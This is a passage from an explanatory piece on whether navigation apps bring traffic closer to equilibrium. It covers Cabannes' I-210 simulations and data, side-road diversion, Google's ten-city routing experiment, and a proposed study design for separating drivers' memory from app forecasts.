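The models measure distance from equilibrium by the average time a driver could save by switching to the fastest route. Cabannes proves that this average saving falls to zero as the share of app users rises, if the other drivers know only some of the routes. A more detailed simulation followed individual vehicles in the area around the I-210, a motorway near Los Angeles. In it, Cabannes raised the share of app users from 10 to 90 per cent for trips between one origin and one destination. The possible saving fell overall but rose slightly at 30, 50, 80 and 90 per cent. The simulated app used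 current and past conditions without allowing for its own effect on traffic, so it sometimes sent too many drivers to the same alternative route.

These results don't contradict the Cologne simulations, because the studies model drivers without an app differently. In Cabannes' models they don't learn from experience, and in the I-210 simulation they can't change route. In the Cologne model they remember a month of trips. App use can bring traffic closer to equilibrium than when drivers are uninformed, but not as close as when they remember past trips. The proof also assumes that app users always end up on the fastest available routes, which rules out overreaction.

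### What the I-210 data show

Cabannes compared measured travel times on the eastbound I-210 between Pasadena and Azusa with those on four alternatives on local roads. Google Maps routinely suggested all five routes in 2017. On 10 March 2014, the motorway was faster until about 4 pm. By then its travel time had risen to match the others, and the times on all five routes stayed almost equal until 5 pm. Cabannes takes this as evidence of a Nash equilibrium and of drivers using real-time information.

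The first conclusion is reasonable for that hour. The second is weaker, since experienced local drivers could also leave a jammed motorway for roads they know. The same thesis suggests that equal times were not typical. Cabannes averaged travel times between 4:30 and 5:30 pm for each week from January to June in both 2014 and 2015. The I-210 took about 15 minutes throughout and was always the fastest on average. The alternatives slowed by about 20 per cent, or roughly five minutes, between the two years, which implies that they took about 25 minutes in 2014 and 30 in 2015.

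This could still be an equilibrium in which hardly anybody drives the whole way on local roads. Drivers might leave the motorway only on its worst days, or only for part of the trip. Weekly averages can't distinguish these possibilities.

Cabannes also used detectors in the road surface to count cars leaving the motorway. Between 2013 and 2017, the median flow during the weekday evening peak in March rose by half at one exit and tripled at another. Apps often recommended both exits and became more popular over the same period. But a detector can't show where a car is going or whether its driver is following an app, and Cabannes notes that local traffic growth could explain part of the increase. Comparing these exits with similar ones that the apps didn't recommend would help show how much the apps contributed.

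None of these measurements would reveal repeated swings between routes. Annual medians and weekly averages smooth them out. The record for 10 March shows almost equal times for an hour, so there was no large swing then, but one afternoon is little evidence about the rest of the year.

### Diversion to side roads

Other communities have counted through traffic more directly. Cabannes reports that a study in Fremont, California, tracked vehicles during the afternoon rush hour in 2019 and found that 10 per cent of the traffic expected on the I-680 motorway was using two local roads instead. In nearby Pleasanton, drivers passing through made up 84 per cent of the traffic on one street in 2016. In Leonia, New Jersey, the mayor said that traffic on Fort Lee Road had grown from 4,000 vehicles a day in 2014 to 14,000 in 2017. Cabannes gives the design limit for such a road as 6,300 vehicles a day.

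These figures show that drivers divert to side roads, sometimes in large numbers, but not that an app told them to. A Google Maps error in September 2026 gives clearer evidence of the cause. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the app showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and directed drivers onto a single-track country road. Residents of three villages couldn't get out. The A9 was in fact open, so real traffic conditions can't explain the diversion. Nobody appears to have counted how many drivers followed the app and how many ignored it, which would have been a rare measurement of drivers' trust in a forecast.

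Heavy traffic on a side road is also compatible with user equilibrium. Whether the whole network gains or loses is a separate question, which Cabannes' supervisor Alexandre Bayen called "an open problem" in Route Fifty's 2018 article *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps*.

### An experiment on ten cities

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) summarises a later experiment in which Google changed its route recommendations. The researchers chose about 100 regularly congested road segments in each of ten large US cities. For six months, Google Maps alternated between days when it gave its usual recommendations and days when it steered drivers away from those segments if an alternative took a similar time. The change altered the recommended route for less than 2 per cent of the trips Google observed.

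Alternating days deals with traffic growth, one of the main problems with the I-210 data. Growth over the six months affects both kinds of day about equally, so it can't produce a difference between them.

Across the cities, the median increase in speed was around 2 per cent on the targeted segments. On all affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars, it was about 0.35 per cent, or 0.5 per cent in the morning and afternoon peaks. At 0.35 per cent, a half-hour trip made entirely on affected roads would be about six seconds shorter. The gain was small, but the researchers achieved it by redirecting very few trips, and drivers without the app also benefited.

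This is strong evidence that app recommendations affect traffic, but less direct evidence about equilibrium. The app could find alternative routes with similar travel times, as one would expect if several routes were close to equilibrium. Yet moving drivers between those routes made traffic faster overall, which is possible because a user equilibrium need not be a system optimum.

The design can't show how drivers would adapt. Someone who averages a month of trips, like the Cologne drivers with memory, would hardly notice a change that switched on and off from day to day. If Google made the change permanent, commuters might learn that the targeted segments had become faster and return to them, which would undo some of the gain. What they learned on treatment days could also affect their choices on ordinary days, making the comparison between the two less clear.

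In an earlier Google study, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) estimate that the app saved its users in Salt Lake City 6.5 per cent of their travel time. This figure is much larger, but it is for a different quantity. They calculated it with a traffic simulation based on conditions during the Covid-19 pandemic rather than measuring it directly.

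### Why field data rarely separate memory from forecasts

To compare drivers who follow forecasts with drivers who use memory, a researcher needs to know both what trips each driver took in the past and what information that driver saw. The GPS data from Minneapolis record drivers' past trips but not the information they saw, and road detectors record neither. Google's experiment changed the information, but the published results describe roads, not the past trips of individual drivers.

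Real apps also blur the distinction between forecast and memory. Google Maps bases its forecasts partly on historical data (Wang, 2026, *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*), so they contain something like a shared memory. When a route has been slow for weeks, the forecast and the driver's own experience will usually agree, and researchers then can't tell from her choice which one she followed.

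Changes in demand create another problem. Take two equal routes that take $10 + 0.2n$ minutes when $n$ cars use them, and suppose a detector on route 1 counts 55 cars on Monday and 45 on Tuesday. There are at least two explanations:

| | Route 1, Monday | Route 2, Monday | Route 1, Tuesday | Route 2, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand falls from 110 to 90 | 55 cars, 21 min | 55 cars, 21 min | 45 cars, 19 min | 45 cars, 19 min |
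| Drivers swing between routes | 55 cars, 21 min | 45 cars, 19 min | 45 cars, 19 min | 55 cars, 21 min |

Traffic is at equilibrium on both days in the first case and on neither day in the second, but Route 1 looks the same in both cases. Researchers can tell them apart only by measuring both routes, and a real city has many more than two routes.

Besides travel time, drivers care about tolls, stops, reliability, traffic lights and scenery, according to Zhu and Levinson. If commuters would accept three extra minutes for a more reliable road, that road can stay three minutes slower without anyone wanting to switch. A researcher who looks only at travel times would conclude that the drivers had not reached equilibrium. But if researchers could assume any preference, every traffic pattern would look like an equilibrium, so they need to measure preferences separately, for example from choices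 on quiet days when travel times are predictable.

### Data that would separate them

The most useful data set would follow the same commuters for several months. It would record every route they took, every forecast they looked at, and the travel times on the routes they didn't take. For two routes, a researcher could then fit a model such as

$$\log\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} = a_i + h\,y_{i,t-1} - m\,M_{it} - f\,F_{it},$$

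where $p_{it}$ is the probability that driver $i$ takes route 1 on day $t$. $M_{it}$ is how much slower route 1 has been on her own past trips, and $F_{it}$ is how much slower the app says it will be. The variable $y_{i,t-1}$ is 1 if she took route 1 last time and $-1$ if she took route 2. The constant $a_i$ represents her lasting preference for route 1, and $h$, $m$ and $f$ measure the influence of habit, memory and the forecast.

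The estimates of $m$ and $f$ are reliable only if memory and forecast sometimes disagree for reasons unrelated to anything else the driver knows. A platform could create such disagreements harmlessly through rounding. An app that shows whole minutes has to round a forecast of 12.5 minutes to 12 or 13, and it could choose between them at random. If a one-minute difference on the screen did not affect route choice but a two-minute difference did, that would also be evidence of a switching threshold.

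The same method could test for overreaction. The app would round a forecast the same way for everyone on some corridors, and separately for each driver on others, making the errors there independent. If shared information causes drivers to move together, traffic should swing more on the first group of corridors. Each version would have to run for weeks to give drivers' memories time to adjust, and detectors would have to count the cars on all the main routes.

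Navigation companies already hold most of the trip records needed. Cabannes notes that France requires them to share traffic data, but that sharing individual routes raises privacy concerns. The companies know less about drivers who don't use their apps, so to study those drivers, researchers would still need volunteers with GPS devices, as in Minneapolis.
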